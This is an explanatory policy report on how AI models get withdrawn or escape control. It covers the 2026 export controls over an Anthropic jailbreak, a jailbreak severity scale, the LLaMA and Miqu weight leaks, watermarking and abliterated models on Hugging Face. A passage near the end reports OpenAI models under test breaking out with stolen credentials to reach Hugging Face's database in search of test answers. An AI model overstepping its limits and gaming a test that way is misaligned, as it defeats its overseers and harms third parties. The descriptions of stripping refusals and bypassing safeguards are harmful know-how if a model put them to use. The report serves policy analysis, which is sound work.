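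Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had over 40 signatures by Sunday evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and later counts were higher. The signatories called the Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, SC Media reported. Most of them had probably not read the Amazon report, since Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had. But much of their argument depended on what competing models could do, which they could judge for themselves.

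Some independent experts are more worried about jailbreaks like this one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, point out that even a limited jailbreak can be dangerous if it concerns a high-risk subject. Both work at organisations that research AI safety, and Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers. They are right in general, because a single serious flaw in banking software could do great damage, but the published evidence about this particular jailbreak still favours Anthropic.

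Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "jailbreak". Anthropic also rejected a researcher's public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5, saying the technique had not defeated the model's safety systems. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* notes that AI companies tend to reserve the word for a complete and reliable bypass, while researchers often use it more broadly.

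### The government's reasons

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the order that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He gave no evidence for this, and did not rely on the jailbreak to justify the order. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) adds that the licence requirement had no end date.

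When officials spoke to reporters about the jailbreak, they talked mostly about Anthropic's attitude to it. One accused the company of "recklessness". Another person familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. White House officials had heard Amodei compare the dangers of his company's technology to those of a nuclear bomb, and could not understand why he wouldn't take down a model with a known weakness. Their question is fair, but it doesn't show that this weakness was serious.

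Officials were also worried about foreign access before anyone reported a jailbreak. According to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party could use Mythos. Press accounts identified a company involved in the dispute as SK Telecom of South Korea, which denied any link with China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Albergotti reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) that the June order was partly a response to suspected access by a China-linked group.

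This helps explain why the order covered Mythos 5. A way around Fable 5's classifiers mattered little to partners whose version had those safeguards lifted on purpose. It seems likely that the jailbreak determined the order's timing and that a longer dispute over who could use Mythos had made officials ready to act.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that does such assessments. Yet CAISI later tested both Fable 5's original safeguards and the new ones, and by Anthropic's account agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Very strong safeguards could still be too weak for a model this capable, but the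 government has not published an evaluation showing that they were.

### Export controls as an off switch

The government had never used export controls to restrict an AI model that people reach over the internet. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law covering emerging technologies and on a regulation about foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but is more doubtful about the legal authority. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if the customer never receives the code or the underlying technology. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests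 that it did not already have that power.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". A customer with employees in Canada sued to have it struck down. In a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked whether other public models had the same abilities, and whether the department had shown Anthropic its evidence and given it a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what would have to happen before the public could use the model again.

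Export controls are also poorly suited to jailbreaks, because they restrict who receives a technology, while a jailbreak works for anyone who knows it. The order worked as an emergency shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality. Otherwise, the company could have cut off foreign users and left Fable 5 available to Americans, including criminals who could still use the jailbreak. Tech Policy Press called export controls a "blunt tool".

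### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline.

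The version with fewer safeguards returned first. This makes sense if the main concern was who had access, because the government could check a list of American organisations that run critical infrastructure but could not check the general public.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that he told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence for either model. He did not say which change had satisfied him, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found the reason unclear.

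By then, Anthropic had promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, share threat intelligence before publishing it, and set aside computing power for official tests. These promises mostly concern future models, so the government gained considerably more from the dispute than a repaired classifier.

On 26 June another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first. Sharing models with the government before release is voluntary under a presidential order of 2 June. But Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part.

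### The repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in the Amazon report, and it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When an attempt does get through, the company says, the answer may contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The figure applies only to the reported technique. Variations may succeed more often, as they did in the benchmark by Peng and colleagues. Anthropic has not said how long the training took or when in the 18 days the classifier was ready, so 18 days is only an upper limit on the repair time.

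Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic was able to block the technique, contrary to her prediction, but she was right that this would make the model worse for defenders. The block caused more false alarms in routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic said it would spend the following weeks reducing them.

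Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which helps programmers whose harmless requests set off the filter. But in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, an attacker who repeats Amazon's experiment may get much the same answer from it.

The repair is still useful if the technique could have been developed into something worse. It is much harder to argue that leaving Fable 5 online while engineers trained the classifier would have given attackers dangerous new abilities. However, Anthropic might have avoided most of the disruption by pausing the model for a day or two when officials first asked. Instead, its best public model was unavailable for more than two weeks, and defenders also lost access to Mythos 5.

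### A scale for jailbreaks

The two sides had no agreed way to decide how bad the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

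The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each step is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
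- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors cannot lower that level, but they can raise it if the formula seems to understate the danger, for instance because a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in very common software. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is a CJS-0, no matter how broad or easy to use it is.

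Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the jailbreak would score as serious, because attackers would have gained something very valuable. Getting a present-day model to find the same flaw scores zero, because every security scanner already detects it, so attackers gain nothing from it.

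By the same reasoning, the Amazon jailbreak would probably be a CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests on weaker models are accurate. This result is convenient for Anthropic, which created the scale, but the reasoning is sound because withdrawing one model does little good if attackers can use another.

But the scale compares jailbreaks with other available tools, so whenever a competitor releases a strong model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of every other model are rated less severe, even though attackers have become more dangerous overall. Each company could then point to the others as a reason not to act. The scale is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but a government cannot use it to judge whether the general level of risk has become too high.

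CNAS proposed its own four axes a few days before Anthropic published the details of its scale. One is depth, or whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a long conversation or an extended autonomous task. Anthropic has no separate axis for this. The more important difference is that CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess the severity themselves. The response could then range from a patch to identity checks or a full shutdown. This process would have required officials to run something like Anthropic's comparison before the order instead of after it.

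Anthropic still labels its scale an early draft. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, the company promises to start deploying preliminary measures immediately "upon confirmation of severity", but it sets no deadline for that confirmation. It gives no response times for the lower levels. In June, Anthropic and the government disagreed about the severity, so this promise would not have settled how quickly Anthropic had to act.

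### Who can report a jailbreak

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, for people who find cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe its terms as unusually open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies about the jailbreak, and publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The company doesn't pay for reports, which may discourage people who could do paid work instead.

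Anthropic already had a programme for universal jailbreaks, but researchers must apply to join it. Participants must keep their findings secret, even after the company has fixed the problem, unless it agrees otherwise. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the cybersecurity programme is more open because of outside pressure after the June shutdown, not because cyberattacks are a greater danger than biological or chemical weapons.

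They support a shared severity scale but object to companies grading jailbreaks of their own models, because a company that advertises strong safeguards has a reason to play down a successful attack. They would prefer an independent organisation to receive jailbreak reports, grade them, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

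## Leaked weights: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and Mistral's Miqu in 2024

Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline and bring it back because the weights stayed on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Meta lost control of its LLaMA weights in March 2023, as did the French company Mistral with a model known as Miqu in January 2024. Meta sent takedown notices, while Mistral's chief executive asked the leaker to credit the company. People could still download both models long afterwards.

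### How LLaMA spread

Meta began offering LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers on 24 February 2023. The largest had 65 billion parameters, the individual numbers in the weights. Universities, government bodies, non-profit groups and industrial laboratories could apply for access, and Meta decided case by case. Applicants also had to accept a licence that ruled out commercial use, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Meta sent approved applicants a link to download the weights.

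CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that somebody posted a link to LLaMA's weights on the message board 4chan on 3 March 2023. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

The leaked model also had so few safeguards that nobody had to remove them. In a letter published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), two US senators gave Meta the example of a message from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money. LLaMA wrote the message, but ChatGPT refused.

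The link on 4chan was for a torrent, a way of sharing large files without a central server. Torrent software divides a file into small pieces and gives each a digital fingerprint, so downloaders can check that it is genuine. Each downloader collects pieces from many other people's computers while passing them on to others. Some torrents use a tracker, a server that helps participants find one another, but it never holds the file, and most torrent programs can work without one.

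If Meta had got one participant in the torrent disconnected, the others would have supplied the same pieces. Takedown notices don't work well against torrents because a notice has to identify where the material is, typically by web address, as Mass Law Blog explains. A torrent's material is spread across its participants' computers. Meta could ask websites to remove the link, but anyone could paste that short line of text somewhere else.

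The main obstacles were the size of the files, which came to about 235 gigabytes and took around six hours to download, and the very expensive hardware that the largest model was supposed to need. But within days, one user had the 65-billion-parameter model running on a single Nvidia A100 chip, rented for $1.50 an hour, and Simon Willison had a smaller version running on a laptop. A software engineer put the same smaller version on Discord as a chatbot, and users got it to produce hate speech. He said he had downloaded his copy legitimately.

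### Meta closes a link

The leaker had left their own download link in the torrent, and it still worked. A programmer named Shawn Presser (shawwn on GitHub) published llama-dl, a short script that used the link to download the weights at up to twenty times the torrent's speed. A couple of hours later, Meta disabled the link, which was the only part of the torrent it could still control.

Presser (2023) noted the closure at 2:43 a.m. Central time on 5 March. By 3:58 a.m. he had uploaded a complete copy of the weights to another company's cloud storage and changed the script to download them from there. The closure delayed Presser's users by 75 minutes, although Meta had acted about as quickly as OpenAI did against GODMODE GPT and the Sora page.

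The link was unique to one recipient, so Meta could presumably have traced whose copy had leaked. That would have helped Meta discipline the leaker but not recover the files.

On 6 March 2023, Meta said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but did not explicitly confirm the leak. It said it would keep releasing models to approved researchers in the same way, according to Reuters' *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims* (2023). Changing this policy could not have undone the leak, but it might have protected the next model from being leaked.

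### The notice against 403 repositories

Meta also began asking websites to remove copies. That same week, Vice described a message from GitHub telling a user that Meta wanted a LLaMA repository (a project folder on the site) taken down. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, had shared the message and warned people not to upload the weights.

The best-documented request is from 20 March, 15 days after Presser moved the weights to cloud storage. In that notice, Meta (2023) named one repository, Presser's llama-dl, and said that all or most of its forks (copies made by other GitHub users) also infringed Meta's rights. GitHub can apply one notice to a whole network of forks if the network has more than 100 members and the sender makes a statement like this. It processed Meta's notice the next day against 403 repositories, including the original.

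The notice against the 403 GitHub repositories removed a tool for downloading LLaMA, not the model itself. An archived file list for shawwn's *llama-dl* shows only two files, a page of instructions and the download script. The forks presumably contained much the same, since a fork starts as an exact copy. The weights remained in Presser's cloud storage and on the computers of everyone sharing the torrent. Other users reportedly put the model itself on GitHub and Hugging Face.

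Meta relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law from 1998. It protects a website from liability for its users' copyright infringement if the site follows certain rules, and GitHub's *DMCA takedown policy* says it is important for the company to keep this protection. The procedure has several steps:

1. The copyright owner sends a notice that identifies the work and the place where the website hosts the infringing material. The sender must have a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and must swear to be acting for the owner.
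2. The website removes the material promptly. It has little reason to investigate whether the copyright claim is valid, because it could lose its legal protection by refusing.
3. The user can send a counter-notice, swearing that the removal was a mistake and agreeing to answer a lawsuit in a US federal court.
4. The website restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the sender of the original notice has sued by then.

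A takedown can be very quick when nobody objects, but an objection can make it temporary. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising a Business Insider report, says the user in this case filed a counter-notice arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright protection. GitHub restored the material, and Meta does not appear to have taken the matter further. The repository was still online in November 2025.

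Meta has not explained why it didn't sue. It may have decided that a script was not worth a lawsuit after the weights had spread. A lawsuit would also have been risky, because a judge might have ruled that Meta had no copyright in LLaMA, and other users could then have cited that ruling against every later notice. Meta's position was also embarrassing, as Business Insider pointed out, because it was claiming copyright in LLaMA while arguing that it could train its models on other people's copyrighted work.

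### From leak to open release

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta on 6 June 2023. They complained that the release had made LLaMA "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done since the leak to limit the damage, including any takedown notices. They gave Meta nine days to answer.

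The senators' most useful question was whether Meta had considered offering LLaMA through an API instead of distributing its weights, which would have let the company cut off anyone who misused the model. But outsiders can't examine or modify a model nearly as deeply through an API. The senators acknowledged that openness helps researchers find and fix problems, but thought Meta had barely considered the risks.

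According to the senators, Stanford took down Alpaca, its chatbot built on LLaMA, shortly after launch because it gave false and troubling answers. *Runaway LLaMA* reported that the university was also withholding Alpaca's weights while it discussed them with Meta. Researchers who followed Meta's rules were therefore more restricted than people who had downloaded LLaMA from 4chan.

Meta soon made leaks of this kind largely pointless. In July 2023, it released Llama 2 for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed most commercial uses. Llama 3 followed in April 2024, and Willison (2024) wrote that it looked like the best openly licensed model available. The leak may not have caused this change, since Meta already shared much of its AI research and its chief AI scientist had said that open models were key to its commercial success. Meta still has some control over its open models. In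 2026, a legal notice from the company led an open-source project called Heretic to remove its modified versions of Llama, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*.

### Whether anyone owns the copyright in weights

Copyright protects creative work by human authors, and it is doubtful whether weights qualify. Engineers write the training code, but no person writes the weights themselves, as Sousa e Silva (2024) points out in *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*

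Two recent US decisions on other machine-made work support the same conclusion, though neither was about model weights. In March 2025, a federal appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that an image could not have copyright if its only listed author was an AI system. Two months earlier, the US Copyright Office had concluded that people can hold copyright in what they contribute to a work made with AI, but that writing a prompt is generally not enough.

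A developer can reply that its engineers chose the training data, network design and training settings, and that the weights result from those choices. This is a reasonable description of the work but a fairly weak copyright argument. Engineers make these choices mostly to improve the model's performance, whereas copyright covers expression and leaves purely functional matters to other areas of law. The engineers also can't predict the value of any particular weight.

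Lawyers increasingly advise companies not to rely on copyright to protect model weights. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026) treats human-written code as a matter for copyright and the weights as a matter for trade-secret law. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* calls contract drafting the last real line of defence. A contract helps against an approved researcher who breaks its terms, but not against someone who downloaded the weights from a torrent without signing one.

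Developers might have a stronger claim to copyright in their weights in Britain, where the law gives copyright in some computer-generated works to whoever made the arrangements for creating them. A court would still have to accept that a list of weights is a literary work or belongs to another protected category. AIMultiple notes that a recent report proposes abolishing the rule on computer-generated works, though it remains in force until Parliament acts.

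The European Union has a separate right that protects investment in databases, and Sousa e Silva's article considers whether it could cover weights. Weights are hard to fit under this right because it covers collections of independent items that people can look up one at a time, such as addresses in a directory, and a single weight has no meaning without the others.

Courts have said much more about whether weights can contain illegal copies of the works that a model learned from. In November 2025, the High Court in London ruled in a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy. A week later, a Munich court decided that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, because they had memorised them. The Munich court addressed the question again on 31 July 2026, in a preliminary ruling on the music generator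 Suno. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* (2026) examines that ruling. The EU's highest court heard a related case against Google in March 2026.

American law is no clearer. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that the US Copyright Act does not settle whether weights are a copy of the training material. On its reading, a work could be "fixed" in the weights if someone can reliably reproduce it from them.

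These cases don't establish that a developer owns its weights. They could even give a songwriter a better copyright claim against a website hosting a leaked model than the developer has.

### Trade secrets

Trade-secret protection does not depend on authorship. It covers information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights on a well-guarded server easily qualify. A company can sue an employee who takes them and anyone who acquires them knowing they were stolen. In the United States, prosecutors can also bring criminal charges.

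This protection is strongest just after a theft, when only a few people have the file. If the weights become generally known, they are no longer secret, and the company has little chance against strangers who download them later. The company would also have to show that it had guarded the weights properly. That could be difficult for Meta because it sent LLaMA to outside researchers, although a confidentiality agreement would help.

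Trade-secret law has no equivalent of the DMCA notice. A website might remove stolen weights as a courtesy or under its own rules, but a company generally has to go to court to force removal. This is probably why companies still send copyright notices about weights. Their legal basis is uncertain, but most websites comply before anyone tests it in court.

### Miqu, January 2024

On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. VentureBeat reported that an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link on 4chan that day. According to its description, the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and people soon suspected that Mistral had made it. An engineer at JPMorgan wondered whether "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

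Quantisation is a form of compression that stores each weight less precisely. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight. The leaked versions took up 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes, according to the file list of miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*. Compression makes a model cheaper to run and quicker to copy and steal, usually with some loss of quality.

The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in early tests Miqu still matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model, on most tasks, and came second only to OpenAI's GPT-4 on one. Another user converted the files back into a form that was easier to train further. The conversion could not restore the lost precision, but it let people build new models from the leaked one.

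Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak on X. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had released a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2, to have something to offer its first customers.

### How a watermark can identify a leaker

A watermark of this kind is a hidden pattern that is different in each customer's copy. Mensch didn't explain how Mistral's worked, but a developer could, for example, choose a few thousand weights and move each one slightly up or down, too little to noticeably affect the model's answers. Twenty weights are enough for 2²⁰ (about a million) different patterns, and the developer can use the rest to repeat the pattern in case some of it gets damaged. If a copy leaks, the developer compares the chosen weights with the original and looks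 up which customer received that pattern.

Compression can erase such small changes. Suppose the developer raises a weight from 0.130 to 0.132, and a compressed file stores only multiples of 0.05. Both numbers become 0.15, so that part of the watermark is lost. A sturdier method is to train each copy to give a particular strange answer to a secret question. The developer can then ask that question of any chatbot it suspects of running the model, without seeing the file. Further training can weaken this watermark too.

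A Hugging Face user asked whether the leaker had evaded the watermark by quantising (compressing) the model. Another replied that Mistral itself had given its partners a quantised version. This fits Mensch's description, and Mistral could have added the watermark after compressing the weights. This may not apply to the smaller files, because the leaker could have compressed them again.

Mensch evidently knew which customer was responsible, but he didn't say whether he had learned this from the watermark. At best, a watermark can identify the customer, who then has to work out which employee took the file. Mistral could cut that customer off from future models, and the risk of being caught may discourage others. But a leaked model runs just as well with a watermark, so watermarking doesn't help to withdraw it.

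### A request for credit

Mensch proposed a change to the model's page, titled *Might consider attribution*, instead of asking Hugging Face to remove the model. The page's history shows that miqudev accepted the change. One user called it the funniest request of its kind ever made. Several people also asked Mistral to publish the uncompressed original. Another user was furious with them, arguing that the model was stolen and that a games company in Mistral's position would have sent takedown notices and possibly sued.

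All three files were still on Hugging Face in April 2025, and miqudev's page was still there that May, sixteen months after the leak. Models built from Miqu have stayed up even longer, and wolfram's *miqu-1-103b-GGUF* was still available in August 2026. Its creator jokingly warned that nobody should use it because it contained leaked weights, but added more seriously that machine-generated weights have no copyright owner who could restrict their use. The model had 28 downloads in the previous month, so most people had probably moved on to better models.

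Mistral's response was more sensible than Meta's, but also easier. The leaked model was old, and Mistral wanted to talk about its successors. Mensch said the company had distributed it "quite openly", which would have weakened a trade-secret claim. A copyright claim would have been awkward too, because Mistral had started from Meta's weights. Mensch asked for credit, which got him publicity for a model he couldn't have recalled anyway.

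Meta had more reason to object because it had promised to control who received LLaMA, and doing nothing would have suggested that its licence meant little. Its takedown notices may also have kept the weights from some casual users who would not use a torrent or search 4chan. If a leaked model could help someone build a weapon, keeping it from casual users would be reason enough to remove it from large websites, even though determined people would still find it.

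### Later leaks and thefts

No AI company appears to have publicly confirmed a leak or theft of a major model's weights in 2025 or 2026, and the closest incidents involved something else.

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published around 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. Fortune noted that the leak did not include the Claude models' weights, and Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release. Anthropic sent GitHub a copyright notice, which GitHub initially applied to a network of about 8,100 repositories, twenty times as many as in Meta's case. Anthropic later narrowed the notice to one repository and 96 forks, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. Anthropic probably had a stronger legal position than Meta, because copyright clearly covers code that people write, though Claude may have written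 some of the leaked code.

A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was more alarming because the site stores so many models. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several of its own models without the usual classifiers, and the models found a way onto the internet. They used stolen credentials and software flaws to reach Hugging Face's production database. ThreatDown, citing OpenAI's account, says the models were looking for the answers to the test.

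In September 2026, US agencies warned about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a large number of answers from someone else's. This can copy much of what the original model can do without taking its weights. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The original model's owner can limit further copying by banning the accounts involved, but it can't switch off the new model, which has different weights and runs on someone else's computers.

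The lack of a confirmed theft is only modestly reassuring. The public found out about the LLaMA and Miqu leaks because the leakers posted the weights where anyone could download them, whereas a spy or a competitor would keep them private. The developer might not notice the theft, and could have reasons to keep quiet if it did, although some laws now require developers to report certain incidents.

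## Models with their safeguards removed on Hugging Face, 2026

Meta and Mistral lost control of weights they had meant to keep back, but most models that circulate without safeguards are based on weights the developer published on purpose. Someone else edited out the refusals and uploaded the edited copy to Hugging Face, often alongside the original. The developer cannot recall these copies, so how easily the public can get them depends largely on Hugging Face.

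### What abliteration changes

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not remove its knowledge of the subject, and someone can edit the model's weights to remove the refusals while keeping that knowledge. According to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the AI researcher Andrew Arditi and his colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internal workings could determine whether it refused. Abliteration edits the weights to disable that part, which leaves the model almost as capable as before but rarely refusing anything.

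The developer can publish a new version with stronger refusals, but this does not change copies people have already downloaded, and someone who chose a version without refusals has no reason to replace it. Casper and colleagues point out that people often modify and repost open-weight models many times, in several countries, which also makes it hard to say who is responsible for any harm.

Abliteration used to take expertise, but Heretic, a free program by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, now automates it and can finish in a few minutes. Very large models take more computing. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about $4,400 abliterating one of the strongest open-weight models as a test. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200, but even the larger sum is small for a criminal gang.

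### How many there are

*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story carried by Michigan Public in May 2026, put the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, compared with about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker's figure for July is more than 6,500, but it also includes models tagged "uncensored" or "heretic", so the two figures don't show how much the total grew between May and July.

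ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides* reports that people published 75 new models without safeguards on Hugging Face in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026, the busiest month. It also reports 22 million downloads in 30 days, an average of more than 3,600 per model. These downloads don't necessarily represent millions of users, because one person can download many models, or the same model several times.

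All these counts depend on uploaders' labels. They leave out models whose uploaders removed the safeguards without saying so, and include weak models that could hardly help anyone do harm. A single strong model may therefore matter more than several thousand others. In August 2026, a much stronger model became available.

### GLM-5.3

The Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company needed time to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. The weights have been on Hugging Face since 28 August, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

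Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, but by the company's own figures, the model improved more at exploiting them. Its score rose from the previous version's 77.2 to 84.5 on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, and from 24.4 to 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests building attacks.

Baptista and Chen reported that the company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals came with the downloaded model, and modified versions were online within days.

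Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The company says GLM-5.3, like Claude Mythos Preview, has strong abilities to build complete attacks without human help. One of the tests was ExploitBench, which uses known bugs in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. Mythos Preview built one in 56 attempts, or 14%, and the difference could be due to chance.

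GLM-5.3 could also find undiscovered bugs, which are harder targets than known ones. An Anthropic researcher left it working on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown bugs and built a web page that could exploit them together to read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the bugs to the browser's maintainer.

In separate tests, Anthropic tried three ways around the model's refusals, 50 times each, in a simulated environment. The abliterated version complied every time. In another test, it still refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90% before the edit, so "full compliance" is accurate only for the simulation. Its scores on science questions did not fall.

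The least effective of the three techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's refusals 64% of the time without changing its weights. Hugging Face could therefore delete every abliterated copy of the model and still host the original, which is vulnerable to this simple technique. None of the three worked against Claude, in two cases because Anthropic's API doesn't give users the access those techniques require.

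Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, as Vonk notes, because it keeps its own weights private and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had reached a broadly similar view twelve days earlier. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber work, though about four months behind the best American models. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 a much higher ExploitBench score than Anthropic did, 61.1%, because it gave credit for partial success and counted the best of three attempts.

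So far there is little sign of the attacks one would expect from these results. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but the weights had by then been out for less than six weeks, and investigators may be unable to tell which model wrote an exploit.

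### One removal in October

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that a user called Audnai had uploaded under a name describing it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". The original weights came out on 28 August, so the edited version was available for at most six weeks.

Another abliterated GLM-5.3 by Audnai was still on the site when Stokel-Walker wrote about the case on 11 November. Audnai says this version refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests, which is plausible given Anthropic's results. Audnai also offered an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1, another open-weight model. A different developer's version of GLM-5.3 was advertised as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its creators claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. It is hard to see why that version should remain available if Audnai's had to be removed.

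Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. Its content policy prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content meant to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms (*Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*). Under the policy, clear violations are subject to immediate action.

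The word "designed" is hard to apply, because someone who abliterates a model has designed it to stop refusing, and it will then help with a break-in as readily as with a violent novel. The clearest evidence of a narrower purpose is what the uploader writes about the model. If Hugging Face removed Audnai's model because of its name, that would explain why the one without "offensive cyber" in its name survived, but it would also mean an uploader could comply by giving the same file a blander name. The ban on generating malicious code may be too broad, because if Hugging Face applied it literally it might have to remove the original GLM-5.3 too.

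The policy is stricter about some other harms. A clause apparently aimed at Australian users requires them to reduce the risk that their uploads "could be used" to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, as ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* shows. That clause applies to what a model can do, regardless of its label. A similar rule for hacking would cover far more abliterated models, and also many ordinary models that are good at programming.

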